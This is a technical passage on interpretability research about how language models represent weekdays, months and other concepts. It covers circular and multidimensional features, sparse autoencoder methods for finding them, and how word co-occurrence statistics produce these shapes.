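A larger hidden state does not help if the relevant vectors still lie in a plane. Chang and McCallum show this with "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". If "queen" minus "king" equals "woman" minus "man", the logits of "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man". The model then cannot rank "king" and "woman" above both of the others, whatever the size of its hidden state. In their example, a text needs that ranking because a jester has to bow first to either the woman or the king. The parallel differences that give gender a single direction therefore also rule out some predictions. In practice the differences are only roughly parallel, so the ranking is possible, but according to Chang and McCallum it is still difficult for models to learn.

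Three dimensions are not enough for every pair of days, because a solid with seven corners has at most 15 edges. Four are enough. One solution gives each day a second pair of coordinates that goes round twice a week, known as the second harmonic:

u_k = (cos φ, sin φ, cos 2φ, sin 2φ), where φ = 2πk/7.

To make the days at angles α and β tie, choose h so that the logit of the day at φ is

cos(φ − α) + cos(φ − β) − ½ cos(2φ − α − β).

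Up to a constant, this equals −(1 − cos(φ − α))(1 − cos(φ − β)), which is zero for the two chosen days and negative for every other day. The chosen days therefore tie for the highest value, and a longer h increases the gap between them and the other days.

A slightly different state gives Monday and Wednesday a wider lead relative to its length. It assigns a logit of 6 cos δ − 4 cos 2δ to the day at an angle δ from Tuesday. The first term alone would make Tuesday the most likely day. The second subtracts 4 from Tuesday's logit and adds 0.9 to Monday's and Wednesday's. Monday and Wednesday then have a probability of 0.44 each, Thursday and Sunday 0.04 each, and Tuesday 0.03. Friday and Saturday have almost none.

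Geometers call the shape with these corners a cyclic polytope. *Toric Topology. Chapter 1* (2011) gives the general proof for such shapes, using a polynomial instead of cosines. In *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023) use the same coordinates in classifiers that assign several labels to one input, such as diagnosis codes to a hospital note. They prove that a classifier with 2k + 1 coordinates, one of them constant, can select any group of up to k labels. In a softmax, the constant coordinate adds the same amount to every logit, so it does not affect the probabilities and can be dropped. This leaves 2k coordinates, or four for pairs.

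Making any two of the seven days the top two takes at least four dimensions, however the days are arranged, even if the two need not tie. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) studies search systems that match queries to documents by dot products. It restates an earlier theorem that selecting any k of n documents takes at least 2k + 1 dimensions when n is at least 3k + 1. Seven days and k = 2 just meet this condition, so selection takes at least five dimensions. One of the five sets the threshold for selection, which a softmax does not need, so four remain.

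Adding the third harmonic brings the total to six dimensions and makes the shape a simplex, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a triangle or tetrahedron. Any group of days can then tie for the highest probability. In fact, the model can produce any set of nonzero probabilities for the seven days, because six log-odds against Monday determine them all and h can set each one freely. According to *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), a softmax must get some text's probabilities wrong if the state has fewer than r − 1 dimensions, where r is the rank of the table of true log-probabilities. For seven days and sufficiently varied texts, r is seven, so the state needs at least six dimensions.

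Six dimensions also make the predictions more robust. With vectors of the same lengths as in the four-dimensional example, the lead of Monday and Wednesday over the next-ranked day grows from 2.4 to 9.2. Bangachev and colleagues stress that a small lead is fragile, because a slight change in a vector can reverse the result. A trained model may therefore use more dimensions than the minimum.

If all three harmonics have equal strength, every day is equally far from every other, so the distances don't show the cyclic order. If the first is stronger, the days form a circle in the plane where they vary most, but the weaker harmonics still allow Monday and Wednesday to tie. A visible circle therefore doesn't prove that the days occupy only two dimensions. In either case, the days are the corners of a simplex, where a linear function can take any chosen values, so a linear probe can return 1 for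 Monday, 2 for Tuesday and so on up to 7 for Sunday. Even a probe that predicts the day's number perfectly is not evidence of a direction for "one day later".

In these examples the softmax reads the state directly and the next token is the day itself, so P1 and P4 hold. P2 fails because the concept has seven values instead of two, and P3 therefore fails too, because no single shift can describe a change among seven values. The log-odds equation still holds for every pair of days, but the number of dimensions depends on the predictions the model has to make. It needs two if each day must be able to be the most probable, four if every pair must be able to tie for most probable, and six if every set of probabilities must be possible.

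## When a feature is irreducibly multidimensional

Any two features fill a plane when plotted against each other. A model might represent a text's mood along one direction and its formality along another, but these would be two features rather than one two-dimensional feature. The weekday circle is evidence against single-direction representations only if its plane cannot be split into two separate features like these. Engels and colleagues proposed a definition of features that cannot be split this way, and a method for finding them in a language model.

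### Separable features and mixtures

In this definition a feature is a function f that assigns a vector to each input in some set. The feature is active on that set and absent elsewhere. What matters is the cloud of points that f produces on ordinary text, counting only the inputs on which it is active. To split the feature, rotate the cloud, shift it, and cut the coordinates into two groups a and b:

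R f + c = (a, b),

where R is the rotation and c the shift. The feature is reducible if some choice of R and c meets at least one of two conditions.

- It is separable: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The two parts are statistically independent.
- It is a mixture: p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), with w between 0 and 1. For a share w of the inputs, b is exactly zero, and the remaining inputs never fall in the same place.

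A feature that no rotation and shift can split is irreducible.

Real hidden states are noisy and rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where the minimum runs over all rotations and I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that one part reveals about the other. For a cloud in a plane, they try 1,000 angles and estimate I by counting points in a 40-by-40 grid. The ε-mixture index is

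M_ε(f) = max P(|v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²]),

where the maximum runs over all directions v and constants c, P is the probability over inputs and E the average. In a plane, this is the largest share of points that fits into one thin, straight band. The band's half-width is a fraction ε of the points' root-mean-square distance from its centre line, and the tests use ε = 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index, which makes the first name somewhat confusing.

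### Five shapes

The table gives both indices for ideal shapes, calculated from the formulas. The breeds and the seven points are equally frequent.

| Shape | Separability index (bits) | Mixture index | Exact definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud | 0 | 0.08 | separable |
| Latitude and longitude, spread evenly over a rectangle | 0 | 0.11 | separable |
| Three dog breeds at the corners of a triangle | 0.92 | 0.67 | mixture |
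| Full circle | unbounded | 0.22 | irreducible |
| Seven points on a circle | 1.95 | 0.29 | mixture |

A Gaussian cloud is a bell-shaped scatter of points. Even if it is long and tilted, rotating it so that its long axis lines up with a coordinate axis makes the coordinates independent.

The dog breeds have a one-hot code, in which each breed has its own coordinate, equal to 1 for that breed and 0 for all others. The possible values are the corners of a simplex. The poodle coordinate is zero for every dog that is not a poodle, so the feature is a mixture, and with n breeds the mixture index is (n − 1)/n. This matches the intuition that "breed of dog" is a list of separate yes-or-no features, only one of which applies to any given dog.

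Latitude and longitude always occur together, so they are not a mixture, but Engels and colleagues do not count them as one feature because they treat the two as independent. Whether they are independent depends on the places in the data. In the mainland United States, for example, the southernmost places are in Florida and Texas, so a low latitude narrows down the longitude considerably.

A model may also encode more about a place than its two coordinates. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on the names of 17,381 American places and searched for any smooth function of location that a linear probe could read from the hidden states. The best function was easier to read than either latitude or longitude, and after a rotation many of the functions picked out single states. A function that is high in Colorado and low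 everywhere else cannot be the sum of a latitude part and a longitude part, so location in this model does not look like two independent lines.

The full circle is the clearest irreducible case. Knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible vertical ones, so the coordinates are not independent, and rotation cannot change this because the circle looks the same after every rotation. The circle is also not a mixture, because a straight line meets it in at most two points, which together have zero probability.

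A full circle meets the definition of an irreducible feature, but seven exact points on it, one for each day of the week, do not. The line through Monday and Tuesday contains two sevenths of the points, which is enough to make the feature a mixture. If the points for each day scatter slightly, as they do in a real model, no line contains a positive share of them and the feature becomes irreducible. But the same scatter also makes the dog breeds irreducible. In practice we therefore have to rely on the two indices, which give only what Engels and colleagues call a possibly subjective degree of reducibility.

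The result also depends on how many dimensions we include. If the weekdays use all six dimensions that arbitrary predictions require, they are the corners of a simplex, just as seven dog breeds would be. A flat subspace through any six corners misses only the seventh, so the mixture index rises from 2/7 in the plane to 6/7. This holds even if the four extra dimensions are much weaker than the circle, because the band's width scales with the spread of the points. So the weekday feature can be close to irreducible in its most visible plane but a clear mixture in the full space it occupies.

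### The multidimensional superposition hypothesis

Engels and colleagues extend the superposition hypothesis from single directions to small subspaces:

h = Σ V_i f_i(t).

Here t is the input, f_i(t) is the value of an irreducible feature, and V_i is a matrix that places this value in the hidden state. Each feature is inactive on most inputs, where f_i(t) is zero. There are many more features than dimensions in the hidden state, and the subspaces of any two features are nearly perpendicular, meaning the dot product of a unit vector from one with a unit vector from the other is at most a small number δ.

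This is meaning (b) of "linear", with the added requirement that the parts be irreducible. The one-dimensional hypothesis could also describe a weekday circle, as one feature for the cosine and another for the sine, but it would not explain why the two always occur together and why their squares sum to a constant. Under the new hypothesis they form a single feature, which reduces capacity somewhat. The number of subspaces that fit can still grow exponentially with the dimension of the hidden state, but in Engels and colleagues' lower bound, the exponent shrinks with the square of the features' dimension.

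### Searching with sparse autoencoders

To look for such features without knowing them in advance, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Its training minimizes

‖h − D ReLU(E h)‖² + a penalty for active elements.

The columns of D are the dictionary elements. The matrix E determines how strongly each one is active, and the ReLU sets negative activations to zero. Researchers usually interpret each element as a one-dimensional feature.

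Two elements could span the plane of a circle, but nearly every point would need both. The sparsity penalty is lower when many elements are spread around the circle and each point uses only those close to it. In a toy experiment, the penalty was 1.93 with two elements and about 1.27 with ten. Two runs with ten elements placed them at different angles, so no single element corresponded to anything special about the circle. However, neighbouring elements point in similar directions, and the search relies on this similarity.

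1. Group the dictionary elements by cosine similarity. For the small version of GPT-2, Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 elements from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. For Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they linked each of 65,536 elements from layer 8 to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a similarity below 0.5 and kept the connected groups, about 2,700 in all.
2. Run many hidden states through the autoencoder and set every element outside one cluster to zero. Discard the states that activate nothing in the cluster. The rest give a cloud of partial reconstructions.
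3. Project the cloud onto its principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the points vary along them.
4. Inspect the projections by eye, or compute the two indices in the planes of components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5 and average them.

On artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, the procedure recovered both circles almost exactly.

In GPT-2, the method produced circles of weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. In Mistral 7B, it produced circles of weekdays and months. In that model, "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January, which suggests that position on the circle reflects the time of week or year and not just the token's identity.

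The researchers found the GPT-2 circles by eye and scored them afterwards. The weekday, month and year clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 by S × (1 − M). Under another formula for combining the two indices, they ranked 8th, 105th and 12th, so the months' position depends heavily on the formula. The ranks are good evidence that the indices detect something these three clusters share, but weaker evidence that a high score identifies a meaningful feature, because most of the other high-scoring clusters have no clear interpretation.

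The weekday cluster stands out from typical clusters in GPT-2, but its scores are far from those of an ideal shape. Engels and colleagues measured a mixture index of 0.475 and a separability index of 0.95 bits in the plane of the cluster's second and third components. The mixture index means that one thin band contained nearly half the points, compared with 29% if each weekday were a single exact point.

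The circles appear in the second and third components because the first is what Engels and colleagues call an "intensity" direction. Points further along it lie further from the centre of the circle, so the shape is closer to a cone than to a ring. This agrees with Olah's requirement that a stronger feature be a scaled-up version of the same vector. A cone's two natural coordinates, intensity and angle, could be independent, but the cone can still be irreducible because the definition allows only rotations and shifts, and neither turns an angle into a coordinate.

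### Objections to the definition and the evidence

Irreducibility is a property of a cloud of points that depends on the texts, so changing the texts can make two parts of a feature dependent or independent while the network stays the same. The indices also don't show that later layers treat the feature as a unit. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a causal alternative in an appendix. For a fixed set of prompts, this method looks for the smallest subspace whose contents determine the answer, so that copying them from one prompt to another always transfers the answer. The representation is irreducible if this subspace has more than one dimension and no split preserves the answers. They did not make this their main definition because it requires choosing a task first, which rules out an open-ended search. They tested causation separately, by intervening on the circles.

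The small number of examples is a more serious problem for the general hypothesis. Engels and colleagues looked through roughly 500 clusters in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral 7B, and in Mistral they found nothing else that was both interesting and clearly irreducible. They give four possible reasons: they may have failed to interpret some clusters, most irreducible features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may be few such features. The experiments do not show which of these apply. If one accepts the softened indices, the experiments refute the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but they do not establish whether exceptions are common.

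These results are consistent with the weaker meanings of "linear". The circles lie in low-dimensional subspaces and add to the rest of the hidden state, as (b) requires, and two linear probes can read the cosine and sine of the angle, as (c) requires. Modell also regards such curved shapes as compatible with both the linear representation hypothesis and superposition. The results don't contradict the log-odds argument either, because layer 7 of GPT-2 and layer 8 of Mistral 7B are intermediate layers, where P1 fails regardless of the number of weekdays.

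### Whether autoencoders recover such shapes

Later work supports the suspicion that the clustering step misses features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show that an autoencoder can represent a curved shape either with a small, fixed group of elements that spans its subspace or with many elements that each respond to one region. Cosine similarity is unreliable for grouping these elements in both cases, because elements that span a subspace can be perpendicular and elements that respond to distant regions can point in quite different directions. The search for weekdays could work because the elements for neighbouring days are close together. If there were one element per day, evenly spaced in a plane, neighbours would have a cosine similarity of 0.62, just above the cutoff of 0.5 for Mistral.

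Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. None captured the shapes compactly, and reconstructions kept improving as the researchers added elements well beyond the number of dimensions each shape occupies. In the representation of calendar years, some elements responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years, while others encoded the decade.

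They then compared ways of grouping the elements for colours, weekdays and temperatures. Cosine similarity failed to separate the three groups, but measures of which elements tend to be active together, or tend not to be, did separate them. This was a small test, with only three elements per shape, but a search based on the better measure also found a shape that nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. These results make weak clustering a more plausible explanation for the small number of finds in 2024.

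Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) give a mathematical basis for the tendency to tile in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. They consider a feature that fills part of a sphere of radius t in d dimensions. If at most k < d elements may be active at once, the number of elements needed for an error of at most ε grows at least as fast as (t/ε)^((d−k)/k). For a full circle, an error of 1% of the radius requires at least 158 elements if one is active at a time, but only two if both may be active. They prove that even then, a common form of the sparsity penalty favours adding more elements in the same plane.

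Tiling could keep an autoencoder from finding other features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports a simulation in which an autoencoder with 100 million elements used so many of them on a single common curved feature that it found only 3 million features. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they do on a cone, autoencoders stopped gaining from extra elements early on. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is typical of language models.

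One remedy is to build the dictionary from small subspaces instead of single directions. In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), a dictionary of this kind recovered curved shapes in artificial data that an ordinary autoencoder broke into fragments. Dalili and Mahdavi trained such a dictionary on Mistral 7B and found all twelve months in a complete ring within a single unit, whereas an ordinary autoencoder spread them over dozens of elements. In GPT-2, their units were 86% accurate at predicting which weekday, month or other member of a family a text mentioned, compared with 69% for the best ordinary autoencoder, but their reconstruction was slightly worse.

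These units do not always match single features either. One of the GPT-2 units covered days, months, years and seasons together. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) used artificial data with 128 known features, half straight and half curved. Subspace units explained 77% of the variation in a feature on average, against 36% for an ordinary autoencoder. But some curved features split across two units, and up to three straight ones shared a unit.

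Modell's method avoids the grouping problem by starting from labelled examples. When applied to the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books, it found a curve in LLaMA-2 along which linear probes could roughly separate the decades. The method can only find shapes for concepts the researcher has already chosen, so it cannot establish how common irreducible features are.

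## Why word statistics produce circles

In English text, January appears near February more often than near August, and January and February appear together about as often as November and December. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, argue that this regularity explains why representations of the months form a circle. Their proof covers word embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector. They derive the circle from logarithms of probability ratios, which are also the starting point of the argument for single directions.

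### From co-occurrence to vectors

Let P_i be the frequency of word i in a collection of texts, and P_ij the probability that two words drawn from the same short stretch of text are i and j. If words occurred independently, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The logarithm of P_ij / (P_i P_j) is therefore positive for words that attract each other and negative for words that avoid each other. Karkada and colleagues use a close substitute that always stays between −2 and 2:

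M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)].

For two words that appear together twice as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is 0.69 and M_ij is 0.67.

Methods such as word2vec choose word vectors so that the dot product of any two is close to the corresponding entry of M. The best solution uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a pattern v, with one number per word, that M only rescales, so M v = λ v, where λ is the eigenvalue. A d-dimensional embedding uses the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and each one gives word i a coordinate of √λ · v(i).

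The four seasons show how a circle can result. Let M be a for a season with itself, b for neighbouring seasons and c for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the first row is (a, b, c, b), and each later row is the one above it shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Apart from the constant pattern, which shifts all seasons equally, it has three eigenvectors:

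- (1, 0, −1, 0), with eigenvalue a − c
- (0, 1, 0, −1), also with eigenvalue a − c
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue a − 2b + c

The first two patterns place the seasons at four evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. The third moves winter and summer one way and spring and autumn the other. The circle is stronger than the third pattern whenever neighbouring seasons appear together more often than opposite ones (b > c). If b equals c, all three eigenvalues are equal and the seasons form a regular tetrahedron, with every season equally far from the others.

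The same reasoning works for n words in a cycle. Suppose M_ij depends only on the interval between i and j, so that M_ij = C(i − j). A cosine wave that completes k turns per cycle is then an eigenvector:

Σ_j C(i − j) cos(2πkj/n) = λ_k cos(2πki/n), where λ_k = Σ_m C(m) cos(2πkm/n).

A cosine wave is an eigenvector of C because a shifted cosine is a mixture of the original cosine and sine, and the sine parts cancel when C is the same forwards and backwards. The sine wave has the same eigenvalue, so the two waves give equally strong coordinates that together trace a circle. The twelve months have five such pairs and one alternating pattern, which makes eleven dimensions in all.

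### The exponential kernel

The relative sizes of the circles depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls with the interval. On Wikipedia, an exponential decay fits the months well. Karkada and colleagues give the year a length of 2 and use the function, or kernel,

C(x) = Σ_m exp(−|x + 2m|/σ),

where σ is the width of the decay. The sum runs over all whole numbers m because a mention of April can refer to the April before or after a given January, or to one further away. With σ = 1, the kernel is 1.16 for neighbouring months and 0.85 for months half a year apart.

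When there are many words in the cycle, the squared amplitude of the k-th harmonic is

a_k² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²k²).

For σ = 1 this gives 0.184, 0.049 and 0.022 for the first three harmonics. The exact formula for twelve words gives 0.189, 0.054 and 0.028. The first circle has almost twice the radius of the second and accounts for about 59% of the variation between words. A plot of the two strongest dimensions therefore shows a circle, even though the curve the words lie on extends into many more dimensions. Adding a third dimension shows part of the second harmonic, which bends the circle up and down twice, like the rim of a saddle.

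A narrow kernel weakens this effect. With σ = 0.1, a width of about 18 days, the first two squared amplitudes are 0.182 and 0.143, so the first circle would barely stand out. A visible circle therefore requires co-occurrence to fall off gradually, in addition to the circular order of the calendar.

### Tests on Wikipedia and on language models

Karkada and colleagues counted pairs of words up to 16 places apart in 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. In the resulting matrix, the block for the months was close to circulant. The exponential kernel fitted it well except on the diagonal, which pairs each month with itself, and an error there shifts all eigenvalues equally without changing their order. The embeddings formed a circle in calendar order. "May" sat off the circle because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when they located the plane.

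These embeddings come directly from the eigenvectors of M. If the counts have the right symmetry, the circle follows mathematically, so this part of the work mainly tests whether real text has that symmetry. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the test in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, using a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average value for each interval explained 87% of the variation among month pairs. The predicted and actual positions of the months in the first two harmonics had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled.

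A language model is a more independent test, because its hidden states aren't built from this matrix. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the state at the last token. The months again formed a circle, and the similarities between them resembled the predicted ones.

The theory also covers sequences that do not repeat. For the years 1700 to 2020, it predicts an open curve, which appears in both Gemma and the Wikipedia embeddings. The Wikipedia curve has kinks at the two world wars. The theory would predict deviations there, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that co-occurrence depends on more than the interval between years.

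The fit is not exact. The simple version of the theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the Wikipedia matrix's eigenvalues are negative. The researchers extended the proof to this case, but their kernel fits still tend to get the overall size of the circle wrong. They match the relative sizes of the harmonics better.

### Why the circle survives without month pairs

The circle does not depend only on how often months appear with one another. Karkada and colleagues replaced the co-occurrence probability of every pair of months with the value expected by chance, which sets the whole month block of M to zero. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products were close to the values that had been erased from M.

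The paper's abstract describes a slightly different case, in which all sentences containing two months are removed. The experiment left the sentences in place and erased only the block of the matrix for pairs of months, so the counts of months with other words stayed intact. The circle depends on those counts. "Ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. The researchers could still recover the circle from a matrix of only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the month block erased, but not when they replaced the seasonal words with number words from "one" to "seventeen".

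Their explanation is a hidden variable t, the time of year, that influences many words at once. Each word has a season t_i in which it is most common:

P(i at time t) = P_i [1 + g(t − t_i)],

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives P_ij / (P_i P_j) = 1 + K(t_i − t_j), where K measures how much the seasonal curves of the two words overlap. The matrix for all seasonal words is then circulant, and the months are only twelve of its rows.

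The sine and cosine patterns strengthen in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Erasing the month block cannot change any eigenvalue by more than 24, since the block has twelve rows and no entry larger than 2. With enough seasonal words, this change hardly affects the leading patterns, but it does affect weaker ones, so the number of dimensions matters. An embedding large enough to reproduce every entry of the matrix would reproduce the erased entries as erased. A smaller embedding keeps only the strong patterns and fills in the missing values from them.

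### Parallelograms from two-valued attributes

The same method yields single directions if each hidden variable has two values. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe each word by attributes such as gender and royalty, each equal to 1 or −1. They assume that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently, so the ratio P_ij / (P_i P_j) is a product with one factor per attribute.

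Suppose words of the same gender appear together a third more often than chance, and words of opposite gender a third less. With g and g′ for the genders of the two words, the factor for gender is 1 + gg′/3. Its logarithm is a constant plus 0.35 gg′. If royalty (r) works in the same way with a strength β, the logarithm of the whole ratio is

constant + 0.35 gg′ + β rr′.

Apart from the constant, these are the dot products of vectors of the form (√0.35 · g, √β · r). With these vectors, "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" are the corners of a rectangle, so gender has a concept direction.

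This result depends on the logarithm. The plain ratio also contains a term in gg′rr′, which adds a third coordinate equal to the product of g and r. That coordinate changes in opposite directions for the royal pair and the common pair, so the four words no longer form a rectangle. If the attributes have only weak effects of similar strength, a low-dimensional embedding leaves this coordinate out and the words still form an approximate rectangle. Korchinski and colleagues tested Wikipedia embeddings on 19,544 word analogies and found that those based on the logarithm did better than those based on the plain ratio.

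Their assumption implies that "king" and "queen" differ in their association with any third word by the same ratio as "man" and "woman" do, which is close to the matching log-odds that Theorem 3 of Jiang and colleagues requires. Missing combinations weakened the alignment in Jiang and colleagues' simulations, but they do less harm here. Korchinski and colleagues show that parallelograms remain as long as there are many more words than attributes. In a simulation with twelve attributes, they deleted 85% of the possible words and added noise, and most analogies still worked. Analogies also still work when all direct co-occurrences between pairs such as "king" and "queen" are removed, for much the same reason that the circle remains without month pairs.

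### The structure of the concept decides the shape

Both results turn logarithms of probability ratios into dot products, but they rest on different assumptions about the concept. A two-valued attribute can be treated as a cycle of length two. Its matrix has the rows (a, b) and (b, a), and the only eigenvector besides the constant one is (1, −1), so its values lie on a line. With three or more values, the first harmonic is a sine and cosine pair, which spans a plane. A log-ratio argument therefore gives one direction for a contrast between two values and a circle for a cycle in which co-occurrence falls gradually with the interval, so it does not always lead to a single direction.

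Karkada and colleagues also combine the two cases. In their model, every word has a season and a set of two-valued attributes, which affect co-occurrence independently. The logarithm of the ratio is then the sum of a seasonal part and a part for each attribute. The embeddings contain a circle for the season and one direction for each attribute, perpendicular to the circle, which agrees with meaning (b) of "linear".

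Other structures lead to other shapes. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, assume that words co-occur less the farther apart they are in a tree of categories. The strongest patterns, apart from one that depends only on depth in the tree, then separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and weaker ones separate birds from fish or flowers from trees. The unembedding vectors of Google's Gemma 2B show a similar order. Storan and colleagues prove a general version for any symmetry group, a set of rearrangements that leave the co-occurrence statistics unchanged. Their result correctly predicts the circle of fifths, the traditional arrangement of musical keys, in the chord sequences of 371 Bach chorales.

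Circulant structure can also arise from next-token prediction with a softmax, which is a different task from modelling co-occurrence within a window. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (Du, He and Su, 2026) studies the output layer directly. Like Jiang and colleagues, it treats the final states as vectors that training can move freely, but it also limits the total size of the vectors. Suppose there are seven prompts of the form "Starting on Monday, when will you finish the project?", one for each day, and the correct probabilities shift with the starting day. The best possible logits then depend only on the interval between the starting day and the answer, and the dot products among the unembedding vectors also form a circulant matrix. If the answers are interchangeable, like favourite colours, the unembedding vectors form a simplex.

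This result applies where P1 and P4 hold, but it does not produce a single direction for the days. It does not guarantee a visible circle either, because the dot products between the vertices of a regular simplex also form a circulant matrix.

### Circles in autoencoders

A network can also learn the circle by compressing correlated inputs. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes autoencoders that receive a list of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage and reconstruct it from a smaller hidden state. With 1,000 hidden dimensions, the vectors for the months formed a circle, and those for words such as "Christmas" pointed towards the months they appear with. The overlap between the vectors for "December" and "Christmas" makes the reconstruction more accurate, because the presence of "December" in a passage is evidence for "Christmas". Earlier accounts of superposition treat such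 overlap as interference.

The circle depended on having few hidden dimensions. In a test with twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle, the autoencoder arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six hidden dimensions. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. The circle of months learned from real text also disappeared as the hidden state grew.

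The dot products of word embeddings have to match the co-occurrence values however many dimensions there are. An autoencoder only has to rebuild its input, and with enough dimensions it can do that without using the correlations. It is unclear which of the two is the better guide to a language model, but the comparison suggests that the same word statistics can produce a circle in one network but not in another.

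The task a network learns can also produce circles, even when its inputs are uncorrelated. The same paper examines a network trained to add numbers that wrap around, as on a clock. No pair of numbers occurred more often than any other, yet the network arranged the numbers in circles because it used their sines and cosines to compute the answer. Accuracy stayed at 94% when the researchers kept only the directions for these values, and fell to 3% when they removed those directions.

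### Distance along the curve

If months lie on a curve, the distances between them may also carry information. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that each value has its own unit vector and that, for nearby values a distance d apart, the cosine similarity is about 1 − c d² for some constant c. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so nearby vectors are about √(2c) · d apart. Distance along the curve is the sum of many such small steps, so it is proportional to distance between the values.

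Straight-line distance does not have this property. On a circle of months, months half a year apart are six times as far apart along the curve as adjacent months, but only about 3.9 times as far apart in a straight line.

For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates. Twentieth-century years in GPT-2 did not fit the same pattern, because recent years were too far apart. When Modell and colleagues measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation rose to 0.99. They chose this scale after the first one had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Co-occurrence that depends only on the interval between years cannot explain the uneven spacing, because it would give early and late years mirror-image positions.

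They found such fits only after reducing the text embeddings to a few dimensions. The exponential kernel may explain why. Near zero, it falls in proportion to the interval, not its square, so a curve that includes all the harmonics is too jagged to satisfy their assumption. A curve made of only the first few harmonics is smooth and satisfies it. Modell and colleagues also plotted Mistral 7B's representations of the months and weekdays in three dimensions and found that both loops bend out of the plane, as they would with a second harmonic.

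### What remains unshown about deep layers

The theorems about co-occurrence apply to models that give each word a fixed vector. The residual stream could carry a circle from a transformer's token vectors to later layers, but Storan and colleagues acknowledge that extending their theorems to hidden states depends on an empirical assumption.

Later layers can change the circle as well as pass it on, as the word "May" shows. Karkada and colleagues found that "May" stayed off the circle at every layer when they gave Gemma only the month's name, but that this distortion faded from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that the word meant a month. A theory with one vector per word cannot describe this change. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes more generally that such theories explain a static geometry but not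 how layers transform it. It also reports that average attention between words correlates strongly with their co-occurrence, so attention may be one way word statistics keep influencing later layers.

The perturbation test changed the counts behind word embeddings, so it leaves open whether word statistics also produce the circles in a language model's deep layers. To find out, researchers would have to train a language model on altered text and see whether its circles change.

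The function of the circles is also unclear. GPT-2 has them but can't do calendar arithmetic, which is consistent with the circles coming from word statistics. Llama 3.1 8B can do such arithmetic, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that it adds the numbers in base 10 and converts the sum back into a circular form in late layers. A circle in a late layer may therefore be inherited from the token vectors or computed anew, and we can't tell which from its shape alone.

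## What the weekday and month circles do inside language models

GPT-2 represents the weekdays in a circle, but it cannot count forward through them. When Engels and colleagues asked it which day comes one to seven days after each weekday, it answered 8 of 49 prompts correctly, and random guessing would get about 7. So a circle does not guarantee that a model calculates with it. Mistral 7B and the Llama 3 models have similar circles and can do some calendar arithmetic, so researchers have used these models to test what the circles contribute to the answers. They have also tested whether a point between two days on the circle has its own meaning.

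### Changing the day by moving it around the circle

The weekday prompts had the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". The 144 month prompts were similar, with intervals of one to twelve months. Engels and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had a higher logit than any other.

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
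| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

Of Mistral's 37 errors, 30 were one day or one month too early. The scores also depend on how the question is worded. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports accuracies of 41%, 92% and 95% for three versions of the weekday question on Llama 3.1 8B, a later model.

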